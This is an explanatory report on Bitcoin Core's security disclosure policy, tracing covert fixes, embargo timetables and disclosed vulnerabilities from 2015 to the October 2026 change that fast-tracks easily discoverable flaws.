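# Bitcoin Core's October 2026 change to its security disclosure policy

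## Bitcoin Core and the problem of announcing its bugs

On 22 October 2026, the developers of Bitcoin Core, the open-source program that most computers on the Bitcoin network run, changed their rules for fixing and announcing security flaws. If an outsider could find a flaw with minimal effort, for instance by giving a simple prompt to a large language model (LLM, an AI system that reads and writes text and code), the developers now fix it in every maintained version as soon as possible and announce it with the fix. *Bitcoin Core Fast-Tracks Fixes, 44% of Nodes Unsupported* (Reiner, 2026) reported that they had previously kept the details of medium- and high-severity flaws secret until two weeks after the last affected version went out of support, which could take close to a year.

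Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or company runs. To pay someone, a user sends out a transaction, a signed message that passes coins to a new owner. Miners, who compete for a reward in new coins, gather transactions into blocks and add the blocks to a shared record, the blockchain. A node is a computer that connects to other nodes (its peers), downloads blocks and transactions from them, checks each one itself against the currency's rules and relays the valid ones. The rules forbid spending the same coin twice, for example, and limit how many new coins miners may create per block. An exchange checks its own node to see whether a deposit has arrived, because no central office keeps an official copy of the blockchain. The rules therefore hold only as far as the nodes apply them correctly. Most nodes run Bitcoin Core, so most of the network shares any bug in it.

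Most of the vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can use to cause harm) that the project has made public allow denial of service, in which an attacker crashes, stalls or overloads a node without stealing anything. By September 2026, Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories* had 25 entries, and about three quarters of them concerned crashes or attacks that use up a node's memory, processor or disk. An attacker could use one of these flaws, CVE-2024-52914 (a CVE number is a vulnerability's entry in a public catalogue), to stall a node for hours with a single crafted transaction. While its node is stalled, an exchange cannot see its deposits, and a miner may be using electricity on a block that is already out of date. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, an attacker could have used another flaw, CVE-2024-35202, to crash every publicly reachable node.

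The consequences are worse when nodes disagree about which blocks are valid. In 2013 the network split in two by accident when older versions of the program rejected a block that newer versions accepted, and each side extended its own blockchain. The older versions rejected the block because of a limit in their database that no one had written down as a rule. During a split, a merchant can see a payment confirmed on one side while the other side has no record of it, and the payer may be able to spend the same coins again there. The episode partly explains the caution around fixes, since a careless repair to the same code could also split the network.

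The most serious flaws let nodes accept coins that Bitcoin's rules don't allow. CVE-2018-17144, which the developers fixed in September 2018, would have let a miner spend the same transaction output (coins received in an earlier payment) twice within one block. Affected nodes would have accepted the block, and the extra coins would have increased the money supply.

### Nobody can push an update

Bitcoin Core deliberately has no automatic updates. Its developers therefore can't deal with any of these bugs as a phone maker would, by sending a fix to every device overnight. Bitcoin Magazine describes the lack of automatic updates as protection for the program's users "against its developers". Anyone able to install new code on most nodes could change the rules of the currency, and a government or a thief could pressure them to do it. The project also makes its builds reproducible, so anyone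 can compile the public source code and confirm that the result matches the program offered for download.

Operators have to upgrade Bitcoin Core by hand, so they first need to know that there is a reason to upgrade. The release notes for version 29.1 contain instructions to shut down the old version, wait until it has stopped completely and run the installer. Anyone who wants security notices has to subscribe to a mailing list.

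Upgrading is a small chore for a hobbyist, but for an exchange, wallet service or payment processor it is an integration project, as NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Core 32.1 Arrives With Privacy Fixes and New Compatibility Checks* (2026) pointed out about the newest major version. Version 32.1 omits some outdated fields from the data the node sends to other programs, unless the operator re-enables them. Software that expects those fields can fail even though the node itself runs normally. A business also needs to be able to return to the old version if something breaks. If its node manages wallet data, it has to check beforehand whether the old version can still read the new format. The upgrade may also convert the node's data directory, which takes more time, according to Chowdhary's *Bitcoin Core Node-Stall Bug Leaves 29.x Users Without a Fix* (2026).

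Many operators put off upgrading, some of them for years. The latest count by version, dated 18 October 2026, comes from the monitoring system that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany describes in *Bitcoin Monitoring*. Reiner reported that 3,671 of the 8,422 public nodes identifying themselves as Bitcoin Core (43.6%) ran versions past their end of life, the date after which a version receives no more fixes. Another 3,243 ran 31.x, the newest line at the time, leaving about 1,500 on 30.x and 29.x together. Nine days later 29.x reached its end of life, so any 29.x nodes not upgraded by then will have added to the unsupported share.

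Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) is older, from 6 March, but it counts each release separately. Of 23,354 reachable nodes, 1,335 ran 26.0, a release from December 2023 whose line had received no fixes for eleven months. Another 1,671 ran 29.0, whose line was still fully supported, but they lacked the fixes in 29.1 and 29.2, which were already out. More than 2,000 nodes ran Bitcoin Knots, a variant of Bitcoin Core whose users depend on its own maintainer to carry fixes over.

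The Bitnodes total is nearly three times KIT's, probably because 14,777 of its nodes had addresses on Tor, an anonymity network. The other 8,577 come close to KIT's number. Both counts rely on the version each node reports, and both miss nodes that accept no incoming connections. Neither records what a node is used for, so the 1,335 nodes on 26.0 could include both a payment company's node and a machine its owner has forgotten.

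### Major releases, point releases and end of life

Bitcoin Core's developers publish major releases, such as 31.0, which start a new numbered line and add features, and point releases within that line, such as 31.2 and 31.3, which mainly contain fixes. Bitcoin Core's *Software Life Cycle* sets a goal of one major release about every six months and commits the project to maintaining the three newest lines. Each new major release therefore ends maintenance of the oldest of those lines, which then generally stops receiving security fixes. Recent lines have been supported for between sixteen and nineteen months.

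| Line | First release | End of life |
|---|---|---|
| 26.x | 6 December 2023 | 14 April 2025 |
| 27.x | 16 April 2024 | 10 October 2025 |
| 28.x | 2 October 2024 | 19 April 2026 |
| 29.x | 14 April 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| 30.x | 10 October 2025 | with the release of 33.x |
| 31.x | 19 April 2026 | with the release of 34.x |
| 32.x | 27 October 2026 | with the release of 35.x |

(The 32.x line opened with 32.1. The developers had marked a version 32.0 in the source code but, as NewsBTC explained, last-minute problems kept them from releasing it.)

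A major release takes months to prepare. *Release schedule for 26.0*, posted in May 2023 by the maintainer fanquake (2023), set the feature freeze for 8 October and the release for 4 December, and allowed only bug fixes in between. Point releases are quicker, but for these too the developers first publish a test version, called a release candidate, and wait for problems. The candidate for 29.1 appeared in late July 2025, and in *Bitcoin Core 29.1 release candidate available*, Zhao (2025) asked users to try it before the project declared it final.

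Developers write a fix for the newest code first. For older release lines, they have to backport the fix, which means applying it to code that may be quite different. Maintainers usually do this themselves, according to Bitcoin Core Academy's *Backports*, and if the old code differs too much, they either write a separate fix or give up. The standard for accepting a backport also gets stricter as a release line ages, and Bitcoin Core's developers concede, in discussing changes to the currency's rules, that there are not always enough volunteers to manage backports.

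A recent denial-of-service flaw illustrates the delays. Chowdhary reports that the developers merged the fix into the newest code on 6 August 2026 and shipped it in 32.1 on 27 October. They backported it to the two older maintained lines on 17 November and released it three days later in 30.5 and 31.3. Operators on 29.x received no fix, because support for their line ended with the release of 32.1.

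### From a private report to a public advisory

Someone who finds a vulnerability in Bitcoin Core is supposed to report it to a private security address. Bitcoin Core's *Contact Us* also lists encryption keys for three developers, Michael Ford, Ava Chow and Niklas Gögge, so that a reporter can send details that only they can read. Other people also receive mail sent to the address, but the project does not publish their names. When ariard (2024), in *Update security.md with all PGP fingerprints*, asked for the keys of every recipient, Chow replied that the full list stays private to reduce the risk of targeted attacks, and that only people willing to take that risk have published their keys. This answer is understandable, because an attacker who broke into one of those mailboxes would learn about unfixed flaws, but it means that reporters send dangerous information to people whose names they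 may not know.

The project's security team assesses the report. Bitcoin Magazine describes the team as a small group of long-term contributors with a record of finding or fixing such bugs. They confirm that the flaw is real and rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, according to how much damage an attacker could do and under what conditions. Before October 2026, the rating also determined the length of the embargo, the period in which the project keeps a known vulnerability secret. The team can also conclude that a bug is not a vulnerability, or that it is serious but needs no embargo.

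These severity ratings can change late in the process. In October 2025, the project had already announced five upcoming advisories on low-severity flaws when the team raised one to medium. Poinsot (2025) released the other four in *Public disclosure of 4 Bitcoin Core security advisories* and postponed the fifth.

Fixing a security bug without revealing it is awkward because Bitcoin Core's code is public, and so is the review of every change to it. Developers propose changes through pull requests, which anyone can read, test and criticise. For security bugs, the team uses a covert fix. It writes and tests the change in private, then submits it as an ordinary pull request with a description that hides its purpose. The change might be presented as a code cleanup, a speed improvement or a general precaution. Reviewers examine the actual change, but most of them do not know what it is for.

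CVE-2024-52911, for example, was a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A miner could have triggered it with a specially built invalid block to crash other people's nodes. It affected every version after 0.14.0, released in early 2017, and before 29.0. The Block's *bitcoin core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure* gives the timeline. Cory Fields, of MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, reported the flaw on 2 November 2024. Four days later, the developer Pieter Wuille proposed a fix titled "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging". The project merged it in December and shipped it in 29.0 in April 2025.

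In the announcement of that version, *release 29.0* (2025), Bitcoin Core promised to disclose within two weeks any medium- or high-severity flaws that affected 26.x, which had just reached its end of life, and any low-severity flaws that affected 28.x. The announcement did not mention the high-severity flaw that 29.0 had just fixed. Disclosure of that flaw had to wait until 28.x, the last vulnerable line, reached its end of life on 19 April 2026. On 5 May, eighteen months after the flaw was reported, Goegge (2026) sent *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)* to the developers' mailing list. The short message gave the flaw's severity and the first safe version, thanked Fields, and linked to the advisory, the public notice that describes the vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix.

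### What a fix gives away

A covert title hides a change's purpose from a casual reader, but the code is still public. An attacker can compare the code before and after the change and work out what was wrong, a technique called patch diffing. The denial-of-service flaw of November 2026 shows how this could happen. According to Chowdhary, a peer may announce up to 50,000 transactions in one message, and the fix makes the node process each of them only once per message. An attacker who read that change could work out the main part of the attack, which is to send one transaction's identifier 50,000 times.

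Patch diffing is most useful to an attacker after a fix appears in the public code but before people install it. The fix for CVE-2024-52911 became public in early November 2024, but no finished release contained it until mid-April 2025, five months later. Operators then took much longer than that to upgrade.

The developers' case for secrecy rests on this gap. Bitcoin Magazine argues that publishing the details with the fix would show attackers how to exploit a bug and which versions have it. Attackers could then find vulnerable nodes, because a node reports its version to anyone who connects to it. More than four in ten public nodes run unsupported versions. The magazine also grants that critics have a point when they call the practice paternalistic, or object that a few developers know about dangers to everyone else's nodes.

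But secrecy also removes the best reason to upgrade. If a release note mentions only "various bug fixes and performance improvements" (the wording for 29.1), an exchange that needs weeks of integration testing will reasonably conclude that it can wait. CVE-2024-52911 shows the effect. In Bitnodes' March 2026 count, two months before the disclosure, at least 3,524 reachable nodes (15%) were vulnerable, counting only the two most common affected releases, 26.0 and 28.1. A safe version had been available for almost eleven months. Some of those operators would have ignored a warning, but none had been given.

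Secrecy also makes backports harder. If maintainers backported an improvement in debug logging to two older release lines, a suspicious reader would ask why. The project maintained 28.x for a year after 29.0 came out, but operators on that line never received the fix for CVE-2024-52911. The developers have managed covert backports on other occasions, however. The three flaws in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Core Details Mining Bug and Two Other Fixed Vulnerabilities* (2026), which the project disclosed on 10 November 2026, were fixed in 28.3 and 29.2 as well as in 30.0.

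Bitcoin Core cannot wait for every operator to upgrade before disclosing a flaw, because some never do. The older rules delayed disclosure until the last affected release line reached end of life, when any nodes still at risk were running versions that would get no further fixes. The delay gave other operators time to upgrade, but it helped only if no attacker found the flaw in the meantime. This seems to have worked for CVE-2024-52911, although secrecy may not be the only reason. The Block noted that, to exploit the flaw, a miner would have had to spend real computing power on an invalid block and forgo any reward for it. Many of the other flaws in the project's advisories would have required little more than a connection to the victim's node.

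## Before July 2024: secret fixes with no timetable for disclosure

Before adopting their first written policy in July 2024, Bitcoin Core's developers decided case by case when to disclose a flaw. They often waited years, but they published the full details of CVE-2018-17144, which could have let an attacker create coins from nothing, two days after releasing the fix. Eight months later they fixed CVE-2024-52914, which let an attacker freeze a node for hours, but they published no advisory for more than five years.

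### CVE-2018-17144: a crash bug that could create coins

Each input of a Bitcoin transaction spends an output of an earlier transaction. A node has to check that no two inputs spend the same output, or the sender could count the same coins twice. Bitcoin Core had made this check since 2012. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) explains that the developers dropped it in version 0.14 for transactions that arrive inside a new block. They wanted to save time, and the check seemed redundant because the node later marks outputs as spent in its database.

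In 0.14 the later step caught a doubled input, but only through an assertion, a line of code that shuts the program down when something supposedly impossible happens, so a block with a doubled input would crash the node. When the developers redesigned the database for 0.15, they unknowingly weakened the assertion. It now checked only whether the database had an entry for the output, not whether the output was unspent. The node still crashed if the output came from the same block, but if it came from an earlier block, the entry remained, marked as spent, and the node accepted the block. A miner could have listed a 50-coin output twice and paid out 100 coins. Ordinary users could not do this, because nodes still checked for duplicates in transactions that arrived outside a block.

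The report came on 17 September 2018, at 14:57 UTC, in an anonymous email to developers of Bitcoin Core and of two programs for Bitcoin Cash, a rival currency. The sender was awemany, a pseudonymous developer of one of those programs, Bitcoin Unlimited. Gregory Maxwell later published the email in full in *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (2018). Awemany explained how to crash a node, and wrote that the assertion "seems to prevent the worse outcome of monetary inflation". Andrea Suisani of Bitcoin Unlimited pointed out that awemany had timestamped a note about "creating money out of thin air" before sending the email, so awemany may have suspected more than they told the developers. Within three hours Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin Core contributor, had worked out that the assertion did not prevent inflation in newer versions.

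Corallo and the few colleagues who knew decided to announce the crash and keep quiet about the coins. They hoped the crash alone would persuade people to upgrade, without alerting a dishonest miner to what else the flaw could do. That evening Corallo told the heads of the mining pool Slushpool about the crash only, and eighteen minutes later he received confirmation that the pool had upgraded. He then published the fix at 21:57 under his username, in *Fix crash bug with duplicate inputs within a transaction* (TheBlueMatt, 2018). It changed one word of the program, from "false" to "true", which switched the old check back on, and included a test that reproduced the crash. Corallo left the description empty.

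Version 0.16.3 was ready for download on 18 September, about thirty hours after the report. In the announcement, Bitcoin Core (2018) told users that older versions would crash on a block containing a transaction that spent the same input twice, and that a miner would have to give up at least 12.5 bitcoins, then about $80,000, to make such a block. This was at best partly true for operators on 0.15 or 0.16, because their nodes would have accepted some of those blocks, and the miner would have kept the reward as long as most other miners accepted them too.

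The half-truth was less persuasive than the developers had hoped. In *Bitcoin Core update notice*, Wuille (2018) urged everyone to upgrade as soon as possible but gave no details. After the full disclosure, Maxwell recalled in the same thread that some people had dismissed the crash bug because they didn't mind if their node went down for a while. Maxwell thought even a crash bug was serious, since an attacker who can crash nodes at will can split the network and spend the same coins in each part.

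The secret lasted three days. Bitcoin Optech, a group that publishes technical newsletters for Bitcoin businesses, reported in *CVE-2018-17144* that several developers who read the patch worked out that the bug could create coins. On 20 September someone posted the full impact on the forum Hacker News and then retracted it, but the claim kept circulating. The same day David Jaenson, who had found the flaw independently, reported it to the project. Bitcoin Core published everything that evening, sooner than planned, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Details*. By then the developers believed that miners with more than half of the network's computing power had upgraded, and on 25 September Bitcoin Optech (2018) gave a similar estimate for large services.

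Nobody exploited the flaw on the main network, but after the disclosure someone used it on testnet, a separate network for experiments whose coins have no value. Nodes running 0.15.0 to 0.16.2 accepted the double spend. When the valid blockchain overtook the invalid one, these nodes could not switch to it because they could not undo the double-spent input. According to Bitcoin Optech, they stayed stuck until their operators repaired them by hand. An exchange on one of those versions would presumably have had the same trouble on the main network. *Notice of Required Upgrade to 0.16.3* (2018) was therefore too optimistic in assuring users that the network would have rolled back any damage, as was Bitcoin Magazine's explanation that honest miners would soon have built a longer blockchain and even vulnerable nodes would have switched to it.

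Developers of other programs were unhappy with how Bitcoin Core had handled the release. Corallo told them the project had tried to coordinate the timing but had not wanted to wait much past the end of the American business day. Suisani, who had received the original report, knew of no such effort. Bitcoin Core's timeline lists one alert to Bitcoin ABC, the other Bitcoin Cash program, 49 minutes before the fix became public. Many smaller currencies had copied the faulty code, and some probably stayed vulnerable longer.

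### CVE-2024-52914: five years without an advisory

An orphan is a transaction that spends an output the node has not seen yet, usually because the parent transaction, which creates that output, is still on its way. The node cannot validate an orphan, so it sets it aside, up to a limit of 100. Each time the node accepts a new transaction, it looks for orphans that were waiting for it. (This part of the code produced another flaw in 2026.)

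Before version 0.18.0, the node repeated the search for every output of the new transaction (Bitcoin Core, 2024). The work therefore grew with the number of outputs multiplied by the number of orphans. This made the search quadratic, so an attacker who doubled both numbers would quadruple the node's work.

Participants in the Bitcoin Core PR Review Club, an online meeting where developers study changes to the code, later worked through an example. The attacker sends 100 orphans of 100 kilobytes each. Each orphan spends the same 2,000 or so outputs of a single parent, plus one output that the node cannot find. Then the attacker sends the parent. For each of the parent's outputs, the node tries all 100 orphans, and every attempt fails because of the missing output. That makes about 200,000 attempts on very large transactions, where 100 would have been enough, and the old code did not pause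 to deal with other peers. With orphans that were invalid but slow to check, an attacker could stall a node for several hours. Only the parent had to be a valid transaction, so the attacker needed little more than the bandwidth to send 10 megabytes of data, whereas a miner exploiting CVE-2018-17144 would have had to risk $80,000.

A researcher called sec.eine reported the stall to Maxwell on 19 March 2019. Two days later Maxwell replied with a proposed patch, and sec.eine approved of it, noting that it "doesn't attract attention". Pieter Wuille posted the patch as *Make orphan processing interruptible* (sipa, 2019). He accurately explained that orphans can take a lot of computation to handle, and that a node that processes all of them in one go does nothing else in the meantime, but he didn't mention that an attacker could make this last for hours.

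One reviewer, promag, came close to discovering the patch's purpose. The patch put the waiting orphans into a "set", a data structure that keeps only one copy of each item, and promag asked whether duplicates were to be expected. Wuille answered "Yes." The duplicates were half of the attack, because the old code could process the same orphan thousands of times, but promag did not pursue the question. When approving the patch, promag admitted to being unsure about its main change because that part of the program was unfamiliar. The reviewers of the 2018 patch knew that it was a security fix and which kind of transaction triggered the bug, and some of them found the rest within days. The reviewers of this patch had no such hint, and its purpose stayed hidden for more than a year.

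The developers released the fix in 0.18.0 on 18 May 2019. On 22 July 2020 the Review Club discussed the change, and the host asked participants to find the problem with the earlier code. They worked out most of the attack in a public chat, ten days before the last vulnerable line, 0.17.x, reached its end of life. After that date no supported version was vulnerable, but the project did not publish an advisory until 3 July 2024. The flaw's CVE number also dates from 2024, so an operator who searched the public catalogue before then would not have found it.

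### How long other flaws stayed secret

Before July 2024, Bitcoin Core had published full details of only two of the flaws on its list of past advisories, CVE-2018-17144 and CVE-2017-18350. For eight flaws on the list, details came out anywhere from two days to more than nine years after the fix was released.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fix released | Details published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
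| CVE-2015-3641 | Exhaust a node's memory with large messages | 27 April 2015 | 3 July 2024 | 9 years 2 months |
| CVE-2015-20111 | Possibly run code on a node from the local network | 23 February 2016 | 3 July 2024 | 8 years 4 months |
| CVE-2017-18350 | Overwrite a node's memory through a malicious proxy server | November 2017 | 8 November 2019 | 2 years |
| CVE-2018-17144 | Crash nodes or create coins | 18 September 2018 | 20 September 2018 | 2 days |
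| CVE-2024-52914 | Stall a node for hours | 18 May 2019 | 3 July 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| CVE-2024-52920 | Keep a node's processor busy with an endless loop | 3 June 2020 | 3 July 2024 | 4 years 1 month |
| CVE-2024-52912 | Skew a node's clock so that it rejects new blocks | 15 January 2021 | 3 July 2024 | 3 years 5 months |
| CVE-2019-25220 | Crash a node by filling its memory with block headers | 12 December 2022 | 18 September 2024 | 1 year 9 months |

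The length of these delays had little to do with how severe the flaws were. Bitcoin Core (2024) rated CVE-2024-52920 as low severity because the node went on serving its other peers, yet the project did not publish the details for four years. John Newbery, who found that flaw, had even described part of it openly in the pull request that fixed it. The project published the details of CVE-2017-18350, a potential memory overwrite, after two years. Bitcoin Core (2019) openly said that Wladimir van der Laan had hidden the fix for that flaw in a change called "Improve and document SOCKS code".

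Without a timetable, a postponed disclosure could lapse. In *Upcoming DOS vulnerability announcements for Bitcoin Core*, Maxwell (2015) promised in June to publish details of several flaws on 7 July. One of them, CVE-2015-3641, let an attacker tie up 32 MiB of a node's memory with each connection, or more than 3 gigabytes with a hundred connections (Bitcoin Core, 2024). On 7 July, Maxwell delayed the announcement "somewhat" because of unusual attack activity on the network and requests from other cryptocurrency projects for more time. The details came out on 3 July 2024, almost nine years later.

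For most of that wait, secrecy protected only nodes on unsupported versions. The last vulnerable release line reached end of life in August 2016 for CVE-2015-3641, in March 2017 for CVE-2015-20111 (Bitcoin Core, 2024), and in April 2022 for CVE-2024-52912 (Bitcoin Core, 2024). If the developers had followed their later rule of disclosing such flaws two weeks after end of life, all three would have been public by May 2022.

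The official disclosure dates can also make a flaw look more secret than it was. Calin Culianu reported CVE-2020-14198 on 8 June 2020 and posted it publicly the same day. The flaw let a node's list of banned addresses grow until the node ran out of memory. Attackers could read about it for almost eight weeks before the fix was released in version 0.20.1 (Bitcoin Core, 2024). The project published its own advisory in July 2024.

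CVE-2019-25220 was another open secret. Developers had long known that an attacker could crash nodes with endless chains of cheaply made block headers, the short summaries that identify blocks. According to Bitcoin Core (2024), Jaenson independently rediscovered the attack in January 2019, and Braydon Fuller did so later that year. A developer told Fuller that the issue was known and invited him to post his paper to the public mailing list, which he did in October. The attack then cost about a third as much as mining a block, or roughly four bitcoins. By February 2022, more than two years after Fuller posted his paper, the attack cost 15% as much as mining a block, and two developers concluded that they had to act at once and avoid discussing the matter in public.

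### "Never having bugs"

On 3 July 2024, Poinsot sent the mailing list an announcement of the first written policy, in which six developers admitted that the project had "done a poor job" of disclosing serious bugs. Many users had come to see Bitcoin Core "as never having bugs", a belief the developers called wrong and dangerous. They wanted to explain the risk of running old versions better. They also expected that a predictable process would encourage outside researchers to look for and report flaws, and that contributors who could study past bugs would introduce fewer new ones.

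The belief was easy to form from what the project had published. In June 2024, an attacker could have stalled a node running 0.17 with orphans, crashed it with block headers or tied up its processor with a malformed message. The developers had known about all three flaws for at least four years, but the project had published only two advisories, and an operator who read both would have found that neither flaw they described affected 0.17.

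It is less clear how much the belief slowed upgrades, and the developers offered no figures. Some operators had dismissed the 2018 crash even though the project was urging them to upgrade immediately. A large share of public nodes still ran unsupported versions in October 2026, after more than two years of regular advisories, so many operators must have other reasons for staying on old software.

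## July 2024: the first written policy, and how it worked

On 3 July 2024, Bitcoin Core's developers replaced case-by-case decisions with fixed rules. They would rate each vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, and publish low-severity flaws two weeks after releasing a fix and medium- and high-severity flaws about a year after. They kept to these rules, with a few lapses, until October 2026.

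The six developers who signed the policy were Antoine Poinsot, Ava Chow, Michael Ford, Niklas Gögge, Anthony Towns and Pieter Wuille. They had taken on the job in September 2023, at a contributors' meeting in the Azores. Before settling on rules, they gathered the project's old vulnerability reports and asked how they would treat each one if it arrived that day.

Users had about a month's warning. In June 2024, Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #306* (2024) described a draft policy that contributors had discussed in an online chat. The newsletter urged everyone to upgrade to 25.0 or later within two weeks, because the project planned to start publishing flaws in 24.x and older versions. The developers then chose a slower start. *Bitcoin Core Security Disclosure Policy* (Poinsot, 2024) announced that they would begin with flaws fixed in 0.21.0 or earlier and move forward by about one major version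 a month. The six developers also asked to hear from anyone the policy would seriously harm.

Nobody in the thread objected. Eric Voskuil, who develops Libbitcoin, another node program, called the admission of past failures "one of the most compelling statements" from the team in over ten years. He added that the false belief that Bitcoin Core had no bugs had hurt other projects and done "material harm to the community". Antoine Riard, who had worked on Bitcoin software for years, asked for examples, but the thread ends there. Voskuil's complaint is plausible, since a business choosing between two programs could easily have mistaken a short list of published flaws for good security.

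Riard welcomed the policy and suggested that it came when it did because a legal dispute over the rights to Bitcoin's founding paper was taking up less of the developers' time, and because Bitcoin's open-source projects had more resources than ten years earlier.

### Four classes and a timetable

The developers later expanded their short definitions of the severity classes. In September 2026, a month before the rules changed, Bitcoin Core's policy page had these definitions and examples:

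| Class | What it covers | Example | When the project published details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flaws that are hard to exploit or do little harm | A malicious device on the local network could crash a node that had UPnP, an optional feature for configuring routers, switched on (CVE-2024-52917) | Two weeks after the major release with the fix |
| Medium | Flaws that noticeably degrade a node or the network, but with limited scope or only under special conditions | A peer could announce a block and then withhold it, which kept the node waiting for up to ten minutes (CVE-2024-52922) | Two weeks after the last affected line's end of life |
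| High | Flaws with a significant effect, usually exploitable from anywhere on default settings | An attacker could crash many nodes remotely (CVE-2024-35202) | Two weeks after the last affected line's end of life |
| Critical | Flaws that allow coin theft, extra coins or a permanent split of the whole network | A miner could spend the same output twice in one block (CVE-2018-17144) | Case by case |

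Medium and high flaws had the same timetable, so the important boundary was between low and medium. In October 2025 the security team raised a flaw from low to medium, which delayed its publication by about a year. The ratings left room for judgement and depended heavily on default settings. In 2024 the developers gave an example of a high-severity flaw: one that let an attacker on the local network run code on a node. By 2026 they listed a flaw of that kind, CVE-2015-20111, as medium because it worked only against nodes with UPnP switched on.

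The year-long wait for medium- and high-severity flaws came from the release cycle. If the developers fix a flaw in 29.0, the newest vulnerable line is 28.x, which stays in support until 31.0 comes out, two major releases and about a year later. The year starts when the fix is released, so if the fix sits in the public code for months before then, the embargo is that much longer.

Backporting a fix did not necessarily shorten the wait either. The project waited until 29.x had reached its end of life before disclosing three flaws on 10 November 2026, although 28.3 and 29.2 already contained the fixes.

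For low-severity flaws, the developers instead accepted the risk of publishing details while a maintained version was still vulnerable, as Bitcoin Core promised to do for 28.x when it released 29.0. This is reasonable if the severity ratings are right, because an attacker can do little with such a flaw and other developers can learn from it.

The six left critical flaws out of the timetable because they expected each to need its own procedure. The hurried handling of the 2018 double-spending bug supports that expectation.

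### Two weeks' notice

The policy also required the developers to announce, with each new major release, the number and severity of the vulnerabilities they would disclose two weeks later. Operators would learn that an old version had a serious flaw before attackers could read how to exploit it. Attackers would also learn which release contained the fix, but a major release contains about six months of changes, so they would still have had a lot of code to search.

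The developers were slow to carry this out properly. When they announced 29.0 in April 2025, they promised disclosures "if any", without giving numbers. When 31.0 came out on 19 April 2026, they forgot the notice. Poinsot, under the username darosior, admitted this two days later in *doc* (darosior, 2026) and added the step to the project's release checklist.

Chow sent the missing notice the same day. *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released* (Chow, 2026) announced that the project would disclose one medium- or high-severity flaw fixed in 29.0, without specifying which rating applied, and no low-severity ones. The flaw was CVE-2024-52911, rated high, and the project published its details on 5 May, two weeks after the notice.

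A business still on 28.x learned from the email that its version had just gone out of support and had a flaw serious enough for the developers to have kept it secret for a year. Two weeks was a short time for a payment company to run its integration tests.

### Seventeen old advisories in four months

The project published its first batch the same day as the policy. *Public disclosure of 10 vulnerabilities affecting Bitcoin Core &lt; 0.21.0* (Poinsot, 2024) linked to ten advisories, including the one for the orphan attack of 2019. Two more followed on 31 July, one in September and three in October, when Bitcoin Optech summarised them. The August batch, planned for flaws fixed in 23.0, seems to have been empty.

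On 5 November, Poinsot (2024) released the last of the old advisories in *Public disclosure of one vulnerability affecting Bitcoin Core &lt;26.0* and declared the policy's gradual adoption complete. The newest release line with the flaw it described, 25.x, had been out of support for a month. In four months, the number of published advisories had risen from two to nineteen.

Riard found "nothing really new" in the first ten advisories. They may well have been familiar to someone who had followed the code closely for years, but ordinary operators had never had such a list to consult. Riard asked for a unique number for each advisory, so that reviewers could check new code against old flaws. A case that week in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, had shown how such a check could prevent an old mistake from returning. Poinsot replied that the project had already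 requested CVE numbers for the historical flaws.

The email notice of 31 July gave the number of new advisories and a link to the full list, but the developer Peter Todd complained that readers could not tell from the list which two were new.

One of those two advisories described how an attacker could crash a node by flooding it with addr messages, which nodes use to tell each other the addresses of other nodes. The project had fixed the flaw in 22.0, released in 2021. But Eugene Siegel had reported a closely related flaw at the same time, and according to Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #354* (2025), every version before 29.0 was vulnerable to that one. For more than eight months, the published advisory could have led an attacker to the related flaw, which still affected every supported version. The danger was small, because the attacker would have had to continue the flood for a very long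 time.

### A deadline for publishing, but none for fixing

In October 2025 the project disclosed four low-severity flaws that it had fixed in 30.0. It published them on time, but it had been slow to fix some of them. Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #378* (2025) gives the dates. Gögge reported in March 2022 that an attacker could fill a node's disk by repeatedly causing it to misidentify a connection as one to itself, and in May 2022 that an attacker could also fill the disk by repeatedly sending invalid blocks. Siegel and Gögge merged the mitigations for both in July 2025, more than three years later.

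The policy set a time limit for publishing a flaw, counted from the release of its fix, but no time limit for writing the fix. A flaw could therefore stay secret and unfixed for years without anyone breaking the rules.

Siegel had independently found the invalid-block attack in March 2025, nearly three years after Gögge. An embargo cannot prevent this kind of rediscovery, in which someone finds a vulnerability without knowing that others have found it. Siegel reported the flaw privately, but an attacker would have used it. The delay varied between flaws. Wuille reported a rare crash on 32-bit computers in April 2025, and Poinsot merged the mitigation two months later.

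Version 29.1 also included the patches for both disk-filling attacks and the 32-bit crash, but not the patch for the remaining flaw, which let an attacker waste a node's processing power with specially built transactions. When the project published the details, 29.x was still supported but had no fix for that flaw.

### CVE-2024-52911: how an invalid block could crash a node

By September 2026, only one medium- or high-severity flaw, CVE-2024-52911, had gone through the new procedure from private report to publication. It stayed secret for eighteen months, which makes it the best available test of the long embargo.

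When a node receives a new block, it has to check that every transaction meets the conditions attached to the coins being spent, usually by providing a valid signature. Bitcoin Core calls these conditions scripts. To save time, the main part of the program hands the script checks to background threads, which work in parallel. Each check needs some data about its transaction, which the node calculates once in advance. The check gets a pointer (the data's address in memory) rather than its own copy, so the data has to stay there until the last check has finished.

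The developers had added a safeguard, a control object that was meant to wait for the background threads before it was destroyed. According to Bitcoin Core (2026), the safeguard failed because the function created the control object before the data. Bitcoin Core is written in C++, where a function that ends destroys its own objects in the reverse order of their creation, so this one destroyed the data before the control object had waited for the threads.

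This did no harm when the block was valid, because the function waited for all the checks before it ended. But if the block failed some other test, the function returned early and skipped that wait. It then destroyed the data while a background thread might still be reading it, which could crash the node. In theory an attacker could also have run code on the victim's computer, but the developers thought this unlikely because the format of a block limits what an attacker can put in the memory.

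The flaw was hard to see, and Riard remarked in a reply to Goegge's announcement that it had gone unfound for seven years. A comment in the source code stated the correct rule, that the data must remain valid until the checks had run. In the discussion of *validation* (darosior, 2026), Poinsot's later repair of the underlying mistake, the reviewer maflcko suggested that this comment might have helped to hide the flaw. When code and a comment disagree, the comment is usually wrong, but here it was correct, and a reader who trusted it had little reason to check the order of two lines.

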